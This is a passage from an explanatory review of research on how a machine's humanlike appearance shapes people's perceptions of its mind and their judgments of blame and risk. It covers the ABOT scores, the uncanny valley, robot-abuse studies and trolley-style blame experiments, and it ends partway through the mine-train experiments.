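# How a machine's physical appearance shifts public judgments of its risk and blame

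## What counts as a humanlike machine, and how are reactions to it measured?

The way a machine looks can change how people judge what it does. Psychologists and roboticists study this by showing people machines that look different but do the same thing. They then ask participants how much blame the machine deserves, how dangerous it seems, whether they would trust it, or whether the government should restrict it. The answers matter to people choosing a picture for an article about AI, and to lawmakers deciding whether a rule for machines should mention appearance.

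Suppose a company owns two delivery robots that run the same navigation software. One is a box on wheels, and the other walks on two legs and has a head, a torso and two arms. Each turns a corner too fast and knocks down a pedestrian, who breaks a wrist. A witness may still react differently to the two robots. The head and legs may make the witness think the robot was looking where it was going and could have stopped, or expect more skill than the software has. The witness may also just find a walking machine more alarming, or the shape may make no difference to someone who has just seen a broken wrist. The robots also differ in height, weight and how they can fall over, which a witness may reasonably care about. Much of the work in designing experiments on humanlike appearance is separating reactions to a robot's resemblance to a person from reactions to these physical differences.

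### The range of forms

Researchers call AI systems without a robot body, such as chatbots and programs that score loan applications, disembodied AI. A mechanical robot has a body shaped for its function, such as a factory arm or a box on wheels. A humanoid robot has a head, torso and limbs arranged like a person's but is still plainly a machine. Engineers build an android to pass for a human at a glance. *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, which pools 49 studies, distinguishes humanoids from androids by how easily an observer can tell the machine from a real person, and lists silicone skin, wigs and eyelashes as typical of androids.

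There is no sharp line between humanlike machines and others. *Stakeholder perspectives on designing socially acceptable social robots and robot avatars* (2025), an interview study about robots for Dubai, offered participants four looks, including a "hybrid" android that was part human and part robotic. A chatbot can also seem human without a body, because it can talk like a person. Most researchers have nonetheless treated human-likeness as outward appearance, as *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* noted in October 2026.

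### The parts of human-likeness

Roboticists used to call a machine humanlike if it had a couple of suitable features, such as expressive eyes or a friendly wave. *What is Human-like?* (Phillips, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) replaced this with a score from 0 (not humanlike at all) to 100 (indistinguishable from a person), using a collection of robot photographs called the Anthropomorphic roBOT (ABOT) database. According to *Communications of the ACM*, 98 online workers rated pictures of 200 robots for human-likeness, more than 1,000 others marked which of 18 physical features each robot had, and the researchers then worked out which features predicted the ratings.

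The team later extended the collection to 251 robots and cut the list to 16 features, according to lecture slides by Bertram Malle, one of its members (Malle (2019), in *Perceived Mind and Morality of Machines*). About 25 people judged whether each robot had each feature, so a mouth that 60% of them saw scores 0.60. The researchers then used principal component analysis, which finds features that tend to occur together, and identified three groups: body and limbs (torso, arms, hands, fingers, legs), facial features (head, face, eyes, mouth) and surface look (skin, hair, eyelashes, eyebrows, nose, clothing, signs of gender). Together these groups account for 73.5% of the variation in the 16 features and predict 80% of the overall human-likeness ratings. The original analysis had a fourth group, wheels and treads.

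Malle's figures for six robots show why the parts matter.

| Robot | Overall score (0–100) | Surface look (0–1) | Body and limbs (0–1) | Facial features (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UR3 | 6.1 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Thor | 42.3 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.35 |
| NAO | 45.9 | 0.04 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Flobi | 46.3 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| BINA48 | 73.0 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Erica | 89.6 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

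NAO, a doll-sized robot on two legs, and Flobi, which has a full face and almost no body, get nearly the same overall score, so an experimenter who matched robots on that number alone would treat them as equals. Choosing robots with very different scores creates another problem, because the features that differ can change from one comparison to the next. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) used a Toyota service robot (9.85), NAO (45.92) and the android Nadine (96.95) as its low, middle and high conditions. The Toyota robot and NAO differ mainly in their limbs and face, while NAO and Nadine differ mainly in skin, hair and clothing, and also in size.

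The roboticist Tony Belpaeme told Communications of the ACM that ABOT's cut-out photographs on a white background show neither motion nor scale, so a viewer cannot tell a toy from a machine the height of a person. The collection was also dated by the time Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) added 49 robots, mostly from 2023 or later, in *ABOT 2.0*. They changed the question too, asking what people expect a robot to be able to perceive and do, given its looks.

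"Humanoid" refers to different kinds of machine in different studies, so its meaning needs checking in each one. One well-known experiment on blame uses drawings of two repair robots, one mechanical and one humanoid. Another experiment contrasts near-human faces with Honda's Asimo, which is itself a humanoid, and an experiment on threat contrasts an android with NAO. The drawn humanoid is the humanlike case in the blame experiment, but it has more in common with Asimo and NAO, the machinelike cases in the other two, than with any android. A finding that people blame a drawn humanoid more than a drawn mechanical robot therefore doesn't yet show how they judge androids, and a finding that an android frightens people more than NAO does is not evidence that two-legged machines in general are frightening.

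### How a vignette experiment works

Most of the evidence comes from vignette experiments, in which people read or watch a short scenario and then rate it. The experimenter creates several versions that differ in one feature and randomly assigns each participant to one. Random assignment should make the groups alike in everything else, so the experimenter can attribute a difference in their average ratings to that feature.

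In one of Malle's scenarios, a drone is about to strike two suicide bombers when a child appears within the blast radius. A simulation puts the risk of killing the child at 80%. Each participant reads that a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI agent makes the decision, and that this decision-maker either launched or cancelled the strike. Everyone then answers the same question about how much blame the decision-maker deserves.

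An experiment that varies two things at once can find two kinds of effect. Suppose an experimenter crosses the shape of the delivery robot (box or two-legged) with its behaviour (it braked too late, or it never braked), and people rate its blame from 0 to 100. If the two-legged robot gets ten points more blame in both cases, shape has a main effect. If it gets ten points more only when it never braked, there is an interaction, meaning that the effect of shape depends on the behaviour. Many claims about robots and blame are about interactions. Detecting an interaction where the effect exists in one half of the design and vanishes in the other takes roughly four times as many people as a simple comparison within the half where it exists.

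Researchers usually express the size of a difference as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. If blame ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, a *d* of 0.3 is a gap of nine points. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Hedges' *g* is the same quantity with a correction for small samples. A confidence interval gives the range of sizes that fit the data reasonably well. If the interval includes zero, the data are also consistent with no effect.

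An experiment comparing two groups needs about 175 people in each for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations (*d* = 0.3). Studies with physical robots rarely come near that, and the median sample in the 49 studies pooled for *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley* was 21 people. Online experiments recruit more people but divide them among many groups. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* (2023) crossed two decisions with five agents, four robots and a human, which split 624 people into ten groups of about 62. Comparing two groups of that size will usually detect a difference of 0.5 standard deviations but usually miss one of 0.25.

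### From written descriptions to live robots

A written description gives the experimenter the most control over what people learn about a machine but the least over how they picture it. If the text says only "a robot", one reader may imagine a factory arm and another an android from a film. Drawings fix the shape but leave out texture, so they can separate a humanoid from a mechanical robot but can hardly represent an android, which depends on its surface to look human. Photographs show the surface, but they also differ in ways other than human-likeness. *A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables* (Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman, 2022) lists body language, facial expression, lighting and camera angle among these differences between pictures of existing robots.

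To avoid this, some researchers make their own pictures. One common technique is morphing, which blends a robot's image into a person's in steps, though the software can leave ghostly traces that are themselves unsettling. Image generators are a newer tool, but they do not guarantee even steps. *When a feature becomes a bug*, published in November 2026, used generated robot faces with five degrees of human-likeness and tested them on 100 people. The raters did not consistently tell all five apart, so the study kept three. In any study of appearance, it is worth looking for a check like this, which confirms that participants see the difference the experimenter intended.

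Video adds movement. Across the studies pooled in *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, people rated moving robots about a third of a point more humanlike than still ones, usually on a five-point scale, but no more likeable. Live robots add size, sound and physical presence. They come closest to the situations that matter outside the laboratory, but they are the hardest to vary one feature at a time and the most expensive to show to hundreds of people.

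Few participants have much experience with the kinds of robots shown in these pictures. Some will have met a humanoid working as a shop greeter, such as the wheeled robot Pepper. An October 2026 article on the robotics site Robohub reported that humanoids could sprint and box, but that no robot system could yet reliably do a whole load of laundry, and that even folding remained a challenge. Most people probably still know two-legged robots as performers in video clips, and their answers in experiments draw on those clips and on science fiction.

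### Scales and questionnaires

Researchers usually measure blame with a single question, often answered on a slider from 0 to 100. They ask separately whether the act was permissible or wrong, because a person can think an act wrong and still excuse whoever did it. Asking how much blame a machine deserves assumes that it is a moral agent, which many participants reject. When Malle asked people to explain their ratings in a dilemma about a runaway mine train, 33.5% denied that the robot was a moral agent. Some wrote that it has no free will, or that the programmers are to blame. Excluding these people changes the robot's average rating, which then no longer describes the public as a whole.

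The most common questionnaire for general impressions is Godspeed, whose 24 items cover anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence and perceived safety. The experts who run the HRI Scale Database, which rates human-robot interaction questionnaires against a guideline, give Godspeed 23 out of 100. They give 85 to the newer Robotic Social Attributes Scale (RoSAS), which has 18 items on warmth, competence and discomfort. Godspeed does produce consistent answers, with a median reliability in the pooled studies of 0.86 for anthropomorphism and 0.89 for likeability, where 1 would mean perfect agreement among the items. But consistent items can still miss what the researcher wants to measure. Diel and colleagues give the example of the train conductor in the animated film *The Polar Express*. A viewer can feel warmly towards him and still find his animation uncanny, and a likeability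 scale would measure only the warmth.

### The uncanny valley

In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people warm to a machine as it grows more humanlike, until it seems almost but not quite human, when affinity drops sharply into eeriness. In the authorised English translation of his essay, *The Uncanny Valley* (Mori, 2012), he puts the industrial robot near the zero point of his graph, the toy robot halfway up the first hill and a realistic prosthetic hand near the bottom of the valley, because a handshake reveals that it is cold and boneless. A healthy person is at the second peak. He thought movement makes every slope steeper. He advised designers to aim for the first peak rather than the second. He based the curve on his own experience and conjecture.

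Diel and colleagues combined 247 effects from 72 studies of the uncanny valley and found a large average effect, *g* = 1.01, with a confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.22. The less precise studies reported bigger effects, a common sign that weak results went unpublished. When the team dropped the 66 least precise effects, the average fell to 0.68. The rise from the bottom of the valley to a real human was 1.34, and the fall from the first peak into the valley was 0.64. The larger number partly reflects a preference for real people, so the smaller one is more relevant to a designer choosing between a humanoid and an android. Ratings reported in *Neural correlates of the uncanny valley effect for robots and hyper-realistic masks* fit this pattern. Androids scored lowest on liking and friendliness, but on most questions they scored closer to ordinary robots than to human faces.

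*Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley* covers only real robots, or pictures and videos of them, rated on the Godspeed questionnaire by 3,556 people in all. Liking rose with human-likeness and then levelled off about three quarters of the way along the scale, with no drop. Movement did not sharpen the curve, although only 19 of the 131 evaluations concerned still robots. But almost no robot scored above 3.5 out of 5 for human-likeness, and a third of the ratings were of NAO. The researchers concluded that they could neither confirm nor reject the valley, because hardly anyone had tested the region where it should lie. The two analyses are compatible, since much of the strong evidence comes from morphs, distorted faces and other images made for the purpose, while the evidence on actual androids is thin.

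Behavioural evidence is also mixed. In an online game by Maya Mathur and David Reichling, described in Discover, people saw a robot's face and chose how much imaginary money to entrust to it. The money tripled, and the robot supposedly decided how much to return. Sums fell as faces became more humanlike and rose again for the most human ones, but this dip disappeared among robots with unemotional faces. Opinions on the uncanny valley still differ widely. MacDorman (2025), in *Chikamatsu, Mori, and the uncanny valley*, points to large studies that reproduce the curve. In *No Place for Robots*, a critic of Mori's essay objects that people treat a hypothesis almost as a natural law.

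Researchers have proposed at least nine theories of why humanlike machines can be unsettling, and two get most of the attention. The category account holds that a face halfway between robot and human is unpleasant because it fits neither category. The mismatch account holds that people are bothered by parts that don't match, such as lifelike skin with a jerky walk. *Understanding the Uncanny* reports an experiment with 72 people and pictures of 60 robots and humans, which found that both odd features and ambiguity put viewers off.

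Honda, Shibano and Yanagisawa (2026), in *A Bayesian framework for the uncanny valley in humanoid robot design*, express both accounts in one formula. An observer sees a degree of human-likeness *y* and weighs two categories, robot (R) and human (H). Affinity is

A(y) = p(R|y) · ln p(y|R) + p(H|y) · ln p(y|H)

Here p(R|y) is the probability the observer gives to "robot" after looking, and ln p(y|R) is higher the more typical that appearance is of a robot. Near either category, one term dominates and affinity is high. In the middle, the appearance is unlikely under both categories, and affinity falls. When the observer also sees the machine move, the formula includes a penalty that grows with the square of the gap between how human the machine looks and how human its motion is.

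The team tested part of the model with images that morph a robot into a human. Blurring the images people rated made the dip in ratings for the in-between ones shallower, as the model predicts. The model also predicts that people with a vaguer idea of what robots look like will mind the in-between images less. The team tried to create that vagueness by first showing people a blurred picture of a robot, but ratings of the in-between images did not rise.

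## Does a humanlike body make people see a mind in the machine?

If a witness thinks a two-legged delivery robot saw a pedestrian and could have stopped, the witness is crediting the robot with perception and choice, and so with something like a mind. Psychologists call such judgments mind perception, whether or not the thing being judged has a mind.

### Agency and experience

Most of this research starts from a 2007 paper by Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner, who asked people about the mental capacities of more than a dozen characters, including a dog, a frog, God and a robot. The answers fell along two dimensions, agency and experience. Agency is the capacity to do things, such as plan, remember, control oneself and tell right from wrong. Experience is the capacity to feel things, such as hunger, fear, pain and pleasure. People gave the robot a moderate amount of agency and very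 little experience.

*Robots with Display Screens*, a later study of robot faces, reports that the 2007 work linked agency to moral responsibility and experience to moral rights. Something that can plan and choose can be blamed, and something that can suffer can be wronged. On these ratings, an ordinary robot could be partly at fault for knocking someone down but could hardly be hurt. If a humanlike body raises both ratings, people should blame the two-legged delivery robot more than the box on wheels, and also sympathize with it more when a passer-by kicks it.

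Other research has found three dimensions instead of two. A Stanford team sorted Americans' ideas about mental life into body, heart and mind (Stanford News, 2017, *Stanford scholars probe how Americans think about mental life*). Malle also found three, in four studies that drew on more than 70 capacities: affect, social-moral cognition, and reality interaction, which is roughly the ability to deal with the physical world. Malle's division matters for blame because the 2007 scheme puts planning and knowing right from wrong under the same heading. On Malle's scheme, people can think a robot sees and steers well without thinking it knows that running someone over is wrong.

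Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, separate human-likeness, which a designer builds into a machine, from anthropomorphism, which happens in the observer. They point out that the anthropomorphism items in the popular Godspeed questionnaire mix the two. A person who rates an android as "humanlike" may only be describing its face, so using those items to show that humanlike looks cause anthropomorphism is partly circular. Asking people directly whether a machine can plan or feel pain gives better evidence.

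### The 24-robot study

Xuan Zhao, Elizabeth Phillips and Bertram Malle studied this question directly. They chose 24 robots from the ABOT database, ranging from a factory arm to the android Erica, to cover, where possible, the high and low ends of each of the database's three groups of features. Each of 510 people rated the mental capacities of one robot, and the researchers averaged the ratings for each robot, with about 21 people per robot.

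In Malle's slides, a robot's overall human-likeness correlated with the mind people saw in it, at 0.60 for affect, 0.52 for social-moral cognition and 0.49 for reality interaction. Squaring these correlations shows that human-likeness accounts for about 36%, 27% and 24% of the differences between robots, so looks matter, but most of the variation comes from something else. The estimates are also imprecise because there were only 24 robots, and the 95% confidence interval around 0.60 runs from about 0.26 to 0.81. Averaging over raters hides how much people disagree about the same robot, so looks predict any one person's judgment less well than these correlations suggest.

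In a 2018 talk, Malle said that a robot's body, face and surface separately predicted which affective, social-moral and physical capacities people inferred. On that account, two robots with the same overall human-likeness score, such as NAO and Flobi, could give people quite different ideas of their capacities. The set of robots studied limits this conclusion. Every robot with a humanlike surface, meaning skin and hair, also had a humanlike face, so an effect of skin is hard to tell from an effect of skin on a face. The work circulated from 2019 as a preprint, *How people infer a humanlike mind from a robot body*, and Phillips and de Visser still cited it in that form in June 2026.

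Other studies also found that people see more of a mind in machines that look more human. In *Beyond human-likeness*, 42 people played games against a person, a humanoid robot, a mechanical robot and a computer program during brain scans, and the players saw more mind in the more humanlike opponents. *Seeing Minds in Others* examined how humanlike a machine must be before people treat it as having intentions, and found that the more human it looked, the more they perceived intention. However, the relation may not be a straight line, as *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* notes in its review of earlier work.

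A single feature can strongly affect whether people see a mind in a robot. Hietanen, Linnunsalo and Küster (2026) showed 200 adults pictures of 48 robots with and without eyes. *The presence of robot eyes affects perception of mind* (Dolan, 2026) reports that people were much more willing to attribute independent action and emotion to the robots when they had eyes. The researchers also used an implicit association test, which times how quickly people sort paired categories. Tampere University presents the result as a sign that eyes act at a preconscious level. That is one interpretation, since the test measures speed. The explicit ratings matter more for public judgment.

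Near-human machines may also unsettle people partly because their humanlike features suggest a mind. Gray and Wegner (2012) proposed this explanation in *Feeling robots and human zombies*. They showed people the same robot with either its humanlike face or only its mechanical parts visible. People found the robot more unnerving when they could see its face. Their sense that it could feel accounted for the difference, but their sense that it could plan and act did not. People also found a computer more unnerving when it was described as able to feel than when it was described as able only to plan and act, though it looked the same. However, a later analysis of many such studies, discussed in *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, found that describing a machine as able to feel had a negligible effect once people could also see it.

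### When behaviour outweighs the body

Crowell (2019), in *Anthropomorphism of Robots*, reported a contrary result. In his experiment, 99 American students watched a three-and-a-half-minute video of a robot demonstrating its abilities and then chatting with a student about college football. Half saw NAO, a small two-legged humanoid, and the others saw PeopleBot, a five-foot machine with cameras on a shelf and grippers that suggest arms. Both robots had the same script and voice. The experimenter also told half of each group that the robot acted on its own, and the other half that a person in another room controlled it.

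The students then ranked 14 adjectives by how well they fitted the robot. Seven were meant to capture human traits (thoughtful, considerate, sympathetic, embarrassable, creative, devious, jealous) and seven described behaviour (aggressive, agile, active, energetic, fearful, lethargic, muscular). The human traits ranked about half a standard deviation higher for PeopleBot than for NAO, the opposite of what Crowell had predicted.

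This is weaker evidence against the effect of looks than it seems. The 14 ranks always add up to 105, so any gain for the seven behaviour words is a loss for the seven human words. If students ranked "agile" and "energetic" higher for NAO because it moves its arms and legs, "thoughtful" had to slip down the list, even if they thought NAO as thoughtful as PeopleBot. On a separate checklist, where students could call any adjective true or false, the robot's shape made no reliable difference to the human adjectives. On a third questionnaire, they rated NAO the more expressive of the two. Crowell also suspected that NAO, at 1.9 feet tall, looked like a toy, although the video placed both robots' heads at about the same height. The fairest reading is that a humanoid shape did not produce the extra humanlike traits Crowell expected, but the study was too small to rule out a modest effect in either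 direction.

Students ascribed more social traits, both pleasant and unpleasant, to the robot when they thought a person was steering it, again contrary to the prediction. Crowell's explanation is that they were describing the hidden person. Researchers who study robots in public places, where operators often steer them, may therefore find that observers correctly sense a mind but attribute it to the robot instead of the operator.

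Crowell based the study on a theory that people anthropomorphise because they want company, because they want to explain and predict what a thing will do, and because the thing reminds them of what they know about humans. Only the last reason depends much on looks. The wish to explain can make people see a mind in almost anything that behaves oddly. In an earlier experiment that Crowell describes, viewers ascribed more human qualities to the less predictable of two dogs. In 2026 Vonasch and co-workers in New Zealand found something similar with machines. Participants read that a human or one of five robots offered them a free parking spot, in some versions with an extra $10 for no stated reason. The unexplained money led people to attribute more mind to whoever offered it.

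Movement has a similar effect. Malle argues that people anthropomorphize selectively, based on particular cues. Even infants use some of these, such as eyes or actions that respond to someone else's. Phillips and de Visser describe a cycle in which the body sets the first impression and behaviour then confirms or revises it. In their example, a robot with eyes backs away as a person approaches, and one observer concludes that it is frightened while another concludes that it is politely making room. Both observers see a mind in the robot, though only the first attributes a feeling to it. An engineer who knows that the eyes are decorative may see neither fear nor politeness.

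*Beyond human-likeness* is the most direct comparison of looks with social qualities. Participants saw more mind in opponents that looked more humanlike, but how social an opponent seemed had more influence. This finding comes from exploratory analyses of 42 people and still needs testing in larger studies.

### Machines that talk

Fluent conversation is a strong social cue, and language models now make it possible for machines of any shape. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (2026), a review of research on children, argues that a chatbot's responsiveness and apparent intentions may be enough to make it seem like someone, whatever it looks like. It also warns that designers who give a chatbot a robot face or a plain interface to stop people treating it as a person may achieve less than they hope. The argument is plausible, but it shows at most that conversation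 is sufficient, and a humanlike body could still add to the effect.

To find out, an experiment has to vary both how the machine looks and how it talks. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* did this with 193 Korean students and an AI counsellor called Cure, using pictures in a chat window instead of physical bodies. Half the students saw a photograph of a woman and half saw a faceless robotic device. Cure also varied in how much it disclosed about itself. It gave advice as plain fact, recounted a painful experience someone else had told it about, or described that experience and the hurt feelings as its own.

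Words clearly affected how much feeling people saw. In a separate check, 41 adults read all three versions, and their average rating of Cure's capacity for experience rose from 3.24 to 3.78 to 4.34, a total change of nearly one standard deviation. Those readers could compare the versions directly, which tends to make differences larger. The picture had a smaller, unexpected effect. Students rated the counsellor with the robotic picture as more humanlike overall than the one with the woman's photograph. They used the Godspeed scale, which includes an item running from "fake" to "natural", and a stock photograph attached to an AI may have looked fake.

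The effect of what Cure said also depended on its picture. With the woman's photograph, students generally felt closer to Cure the more it disclosed. With the robotic picture, closeness peaked at the middle level of disclosure and fell when Cure claimed the pain as its own. Apparently, people can feel less close to a machine-like chatbot when it claims too much of an inner life. The peak calls for some caution because it occurred in the one group from which the researchers removed 21 people, after a burst of responses that looked unlike the rest. Cure's lines were also prewritten and the students answered by pressing buttons, so the experiment is only indirect evidence of how people would respond to a walking robot that talks freely through a language model.

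### A robot that means harm

The machines discussed so far mostly chatted or stood still, but public judgments about risk and blame concern machines that hurt people. Two lines of research make opposing predictions about how causing harm affects the mind people see in the one who causes it. Moral typecasting theory holds that people sort the parties to a moral event into one who acts and one who is acted upon, so the one who acts should seem high in agency whether the act is good or bad. Research on dehumanization suggests the opposite, since people tend to deny mental capacities to human offenders. Swiderska and Küster (2020), in *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents*, tested the two predictions against each other with a care robot and an elderly man.

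In the first experiment, 125 people read a story in which a man trips and a robot either attacks him or fails to catch him. The attacking robot got lower ratings for agency and consciousness. In the second, 112 people saw a picture of a humanlike robot using a club to attack a man, reaching out to help him, or doing nothing. In the third, 129 people watched an animation in which a robot or a human either kicks a man in the back or runs to his side as he falls. The kick lowered ratings of agency, experience and consciousness about equally for the robot and the human.

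Swiderska and Küster conclude that people see less mind in harmful robots, as they do in harmful people. The pattern supports dehumanization over typecasting, but it is less clear whether malice reduces perceived mind or kindness increases it. Only the second experiment included a neutral robot, which stood and watched. On the seven-point experience scale, the attacker scored 2.67, no lower than the neutral robot's 2.42, while the helpful robot scored 3.39. Agency ratings did not differ reliably among the three. The written story barely tested intent, because readers rated the attack only 2.86 out of 7 for intentionality, against 2.40 for the accident.

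When the human and the robot in the animation behaved the same way, people rated the human higher for experience (5.32 against 2.91) but gave the two almost equal scores for agency (4.50 and 4.35). People judged the kick about equally wrong whoever gave it, but thought the man suffered slightly less when the other figure was a robot (5.68 against 6.09). The researchers had not set out to test that difference, and they suggest that harm from a lesser mind may carry less moral weight. A witness who thinks this way could take a robot's victim less seriously while judging the act just as wrong.

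### The machine as victim

*People attribute minds to robots and corpses that are targets of harm* (PsyPost, 2013) reported experiments in which people saw more mind in a robot or a corpse when someone deliberately harmed it. Psychologists call this the harm-made mind. People seem to infer from the cruelty that there must be someone there to be cruel to. When the victim was a fully conscious human, harm made people see less mind.

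A humanlike body makes people more protective of an AI, as do some other features. In an online conjoint experiment, a method from market research that varies many features at once, 1,163 people in the United States each compared 13 pairs of imaginary AIs and chose which one in each pair would be more wrong to harm. The descriptions varied eleven features, and each person saw seven of them. For some of these features, the table shows how much an AI's chance of being chosen rose when it had the feature strongly rather than not at all.

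| Feature of the AI | Rise in the chance that people chose it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions | 22.1 |
| Recognises emotions | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | 17.6 |
| Humanlike body (against no body) | 15.9 |
| Uses human language | 11.3 |
| Acts autonomously | 10.6 |
| Robot-like body (against no body) | 6.6 |

A humanlike body adds about nine points to the effect of having any robot body. The descriptions already included signs of a mind, such as emotion, so the body may appeal to people directly, perhaps as a mark of being one of us. However, participants only read the words "human-like physical body" and had to picture it themselves. The choices also show only which AI people would sooner spare, and people could choose the same AI every time without caring much about it.

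In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 201 participants each watch one of three videos of real robots, about 35 seconds long, while a webcam recorded their face. In the first, a person breaks the legs off a spider-like robot one at a time. In the second, people kick and push a two-legged robot, repeatedly knocking it over. In the third, people strike, shove and taunt a humanoid made by Unitree. Reported anger averaged 3.04 for the spider, 4.19 for the two-legged robot and 4.12 for the humanoid. Guilt averaged 2.70, 3.46 and 3.15 respectively, though the difference between the humanoid and the spider could be due to chance.

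Facial-expression software detected the most anger in people watching the two-legged robot, which also gave viewers the strongest spine-tingling feeling. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the uncanny valley makes people more protective. The evidence for a valley is slight. Viewers rated the two-legged robot and the humanoid about equally human, and neither is close to the almost-human appearance where Mori placed the valley. Brief angry expressions also averaged fewer than one per person for every robot, so a few expressive viewers could account for the difference.

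The larger difficulty is that the abuse changed along with the robot. Kicking a robot over repeatedly may look crueller than shoving it, whatever its shape, and a robot that gets back up each time seems persistent. Still, the participants' written comments suggest that the robot's shape changed how they thought about the abuse. Many who saw the spider treated it as equipment, and one wrote that it "can't feel any pain, so it's no big deal", while others admitted feeling pity that they considered irrational. Comments about the more humanlike robots focused less on damaged property and more on the abuser's character, and some people proposed protections like those for animals.

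## Is a humanlike robot judged differently for the same choice?

People tend to see more of a mind in a machine that looks more human. If they also hold anything with a mind responsible for its choices, they should blame a humanlike robot more like they would blame a person for the same decision. To test this, researchers give all participants the same story, with the same decision and outcome, and change only the picture of the decision-maker.

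Most of the stories are about sacrificing one life to save several. In the classic one, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone can switch it to a side track, where it will kill one. Philosophers call pulling the switch the utilitarian choice, because it saves the most lives, and leaving it alone the deontological choice, because it respects a rule against killing. Experimenters like these dilemmas because reasonable people defend both options, so a picture of the robot has room to influence their judgment. But the results may not carry over to everyday accidents, such as a delivery robot taking a corner too fast, because the robot hasn't chosen between lives.

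Two research groups have done most of the work on appearance. Bertram Malle and the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz lead one in the United States, and Michael Laakasuo leads the other in Helsinki. The two groups' results conflict, and each group has had trouble repeating its own.

### Humans blamed for acting, robots for standing by

Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015), in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, reported the pattern that later researchers tried to explain. In two online experiments with 316 people in total, participants expected a robot more strongly than a human to sacrifice one person for the good of many, and blamed the robot more than the human when it did not. They blamed a human more for making the sacrifice than for standing by. This difference, the human-robot asymmetry, is an interaction between the agent and its choice, so it can appear even if people blame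 robots less overall.

The finding about expectations has not held up well, though the difference in blame has lasted better. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, reanalysed the answers of 127 people from the original research. Of these, 73.5% thought the sacrifice permissible for the robot and 65.4% thought it permissible for the human. If the true gap were zero, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 36% of the time (*p* = .36), and researchers conventionally look for a figure below 5%. In later, unpublished repetitions by Scheutz and Malle, people again set the same standard for robots and humans.

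### The runaway mine train

The 2015 story called its machine an advanced repair robot but didn't say what it looked like. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, a 2016 paper by Malle and Scheutz with Jodi Forlizzi and John Voiklis, showed readers a picture of the machine. In its story, a repairman, a robot or an AI is checking the rail control system in a coal mine and notices four miners in a train that has lost its brakes and steering. If the train stays on its track, it will hit a wall and kill them. If the agent switches it to a side rail, it will slow down and the four will live, but it will kill one miner who is working there in a headset and cannot hear it.

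An artist drew four versions of the decision-maker: a man, a humanoid robot, a mechanical robot, and a stationary AI that watches the tracks through surveillance cameras. The text about the two robots was identical. The team intended the four drawings to form a scale from machine to person.

In the first experiment, 633 online workers each read one version of the story. They said whether the decision was morally wrong, then used a slider to rate how much blame the agent deserved. Half saw one drawing and half saw a strip of five. The team also varied the wording, because earlier work had shown that mentioning the victim could remove the asymmetry. Half the participants read that the agent had to decide whether to "switch the train onto the side rail", and half whether to "direct the train toward the single miner". In total, there were 32 groups of about 20 people.

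Judgments of wrongness showed no asymmetry, since few people called either decision wrong. Judgments of blame showed none either when the wording emphasised the victim. The result the paper is known for comes from the blame question under neutral wording, which about half the sample received.

In that half, the human got 47.9 points of blame for switching the train and 27.8 for not switching it. The mechanical robot got 24.0 for switching and 31.4 for not switching. Switching therefore raised the human's blame by 20.1 points and lowered the mechanical robot's by 7.4, a difference of 27.5 points (*p* = .014). The humanoid, like the human, got more blame for switching than for not switching, by 10.3 points. The team tentatively concluded that people find it more acceptable for a robot than for a human to sacrifice one person for many, but only if the robot looks mechanical.

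Almost all of the asymmetry in this experiment came from the decision to act. People gave the human 24 points more blame than the mechanical robot for sacrificing the miner, and only about four points less for letting the four die. One probable reason is that 35.5% of participants rejected a machine as a target of blame when they explained their ratings, and such people often set the slider to zero. Those zeros lower the machine's average for both decisions, which widens the gap for acting and narrows the gap for not acting. Komatsu and colleagues left such people out of their later analyses and found the difference on the inaction side. Leaving them out in 2016 did not change the size of the asymmetry, which depends on the difference in blame between the two decisions and not on the overall level of blame.

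### Did the two robots really differ?

The direct test of whether appearance matters compares the humanoid with the mechanical robot. The effect of acting on how much blame each robot received differed by 17.7 points (*p* = .11). The 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to 40 points, so the data are consistent with no effect of appearance and with a very large one.

Malle and Scheutz found that the mechanical robot differed reliably from the human and the humanoid did not. They inferred that people treat the two robots differently, but this result doesn't establish that. The humanoid fell between the other two, 9.8 points from the human pattern and 17.7 from the mechanical one. A study with about 40 people in each group will usually miss a difference of 9.8 points, so the lack of a reliable difference is weak evidence that people treat a humanoid like a person.

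The team ran two more experiments. The table shows how many more points of blame each agent got for acting than for not acting. A negative number means the agent got more blame for not acting. The last column, the asymmetry, is the human's figure minus the robot's.

| Experiment | Human | Mechanical or undrawn robot | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, drawings, neutral wording | 20.1 | −7.4 | 27.5 |
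| 2, drawings | 18.1 | 13.4 | 4.7 |
| 3, one drawing | 17.7 | −5.1 | 22.8 |
| 3, text only | 30.7 | 0 | 30.7 |

Experiment 2, the largest with 941 people, failed to replicate the first experiment's result. Participants blamed every agent, including the mechanical robot, considerably more for acting than for not acting. The only deliberate change from the first experiment was the format of the pictures, which does not obviously explain the failure. The team reported the failure in full.

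Experiment 3, with 423 people, used only neutral wording and a new way to stop the train. The agent could open a chute to drop a heavy cart onto the tracks. The asymmetry reappeared among participants who read only the text. The paper reports *p* = .031, but its test statistic corresponds to about .06 on the usual two-sided test. Among participants who saw a drawing, the comparison between the mechanical robot and the human gave *p* = .08. The humanoid again did not differ reliably from the human, but the paper reports no direct comparison of the two robots in this experiment.

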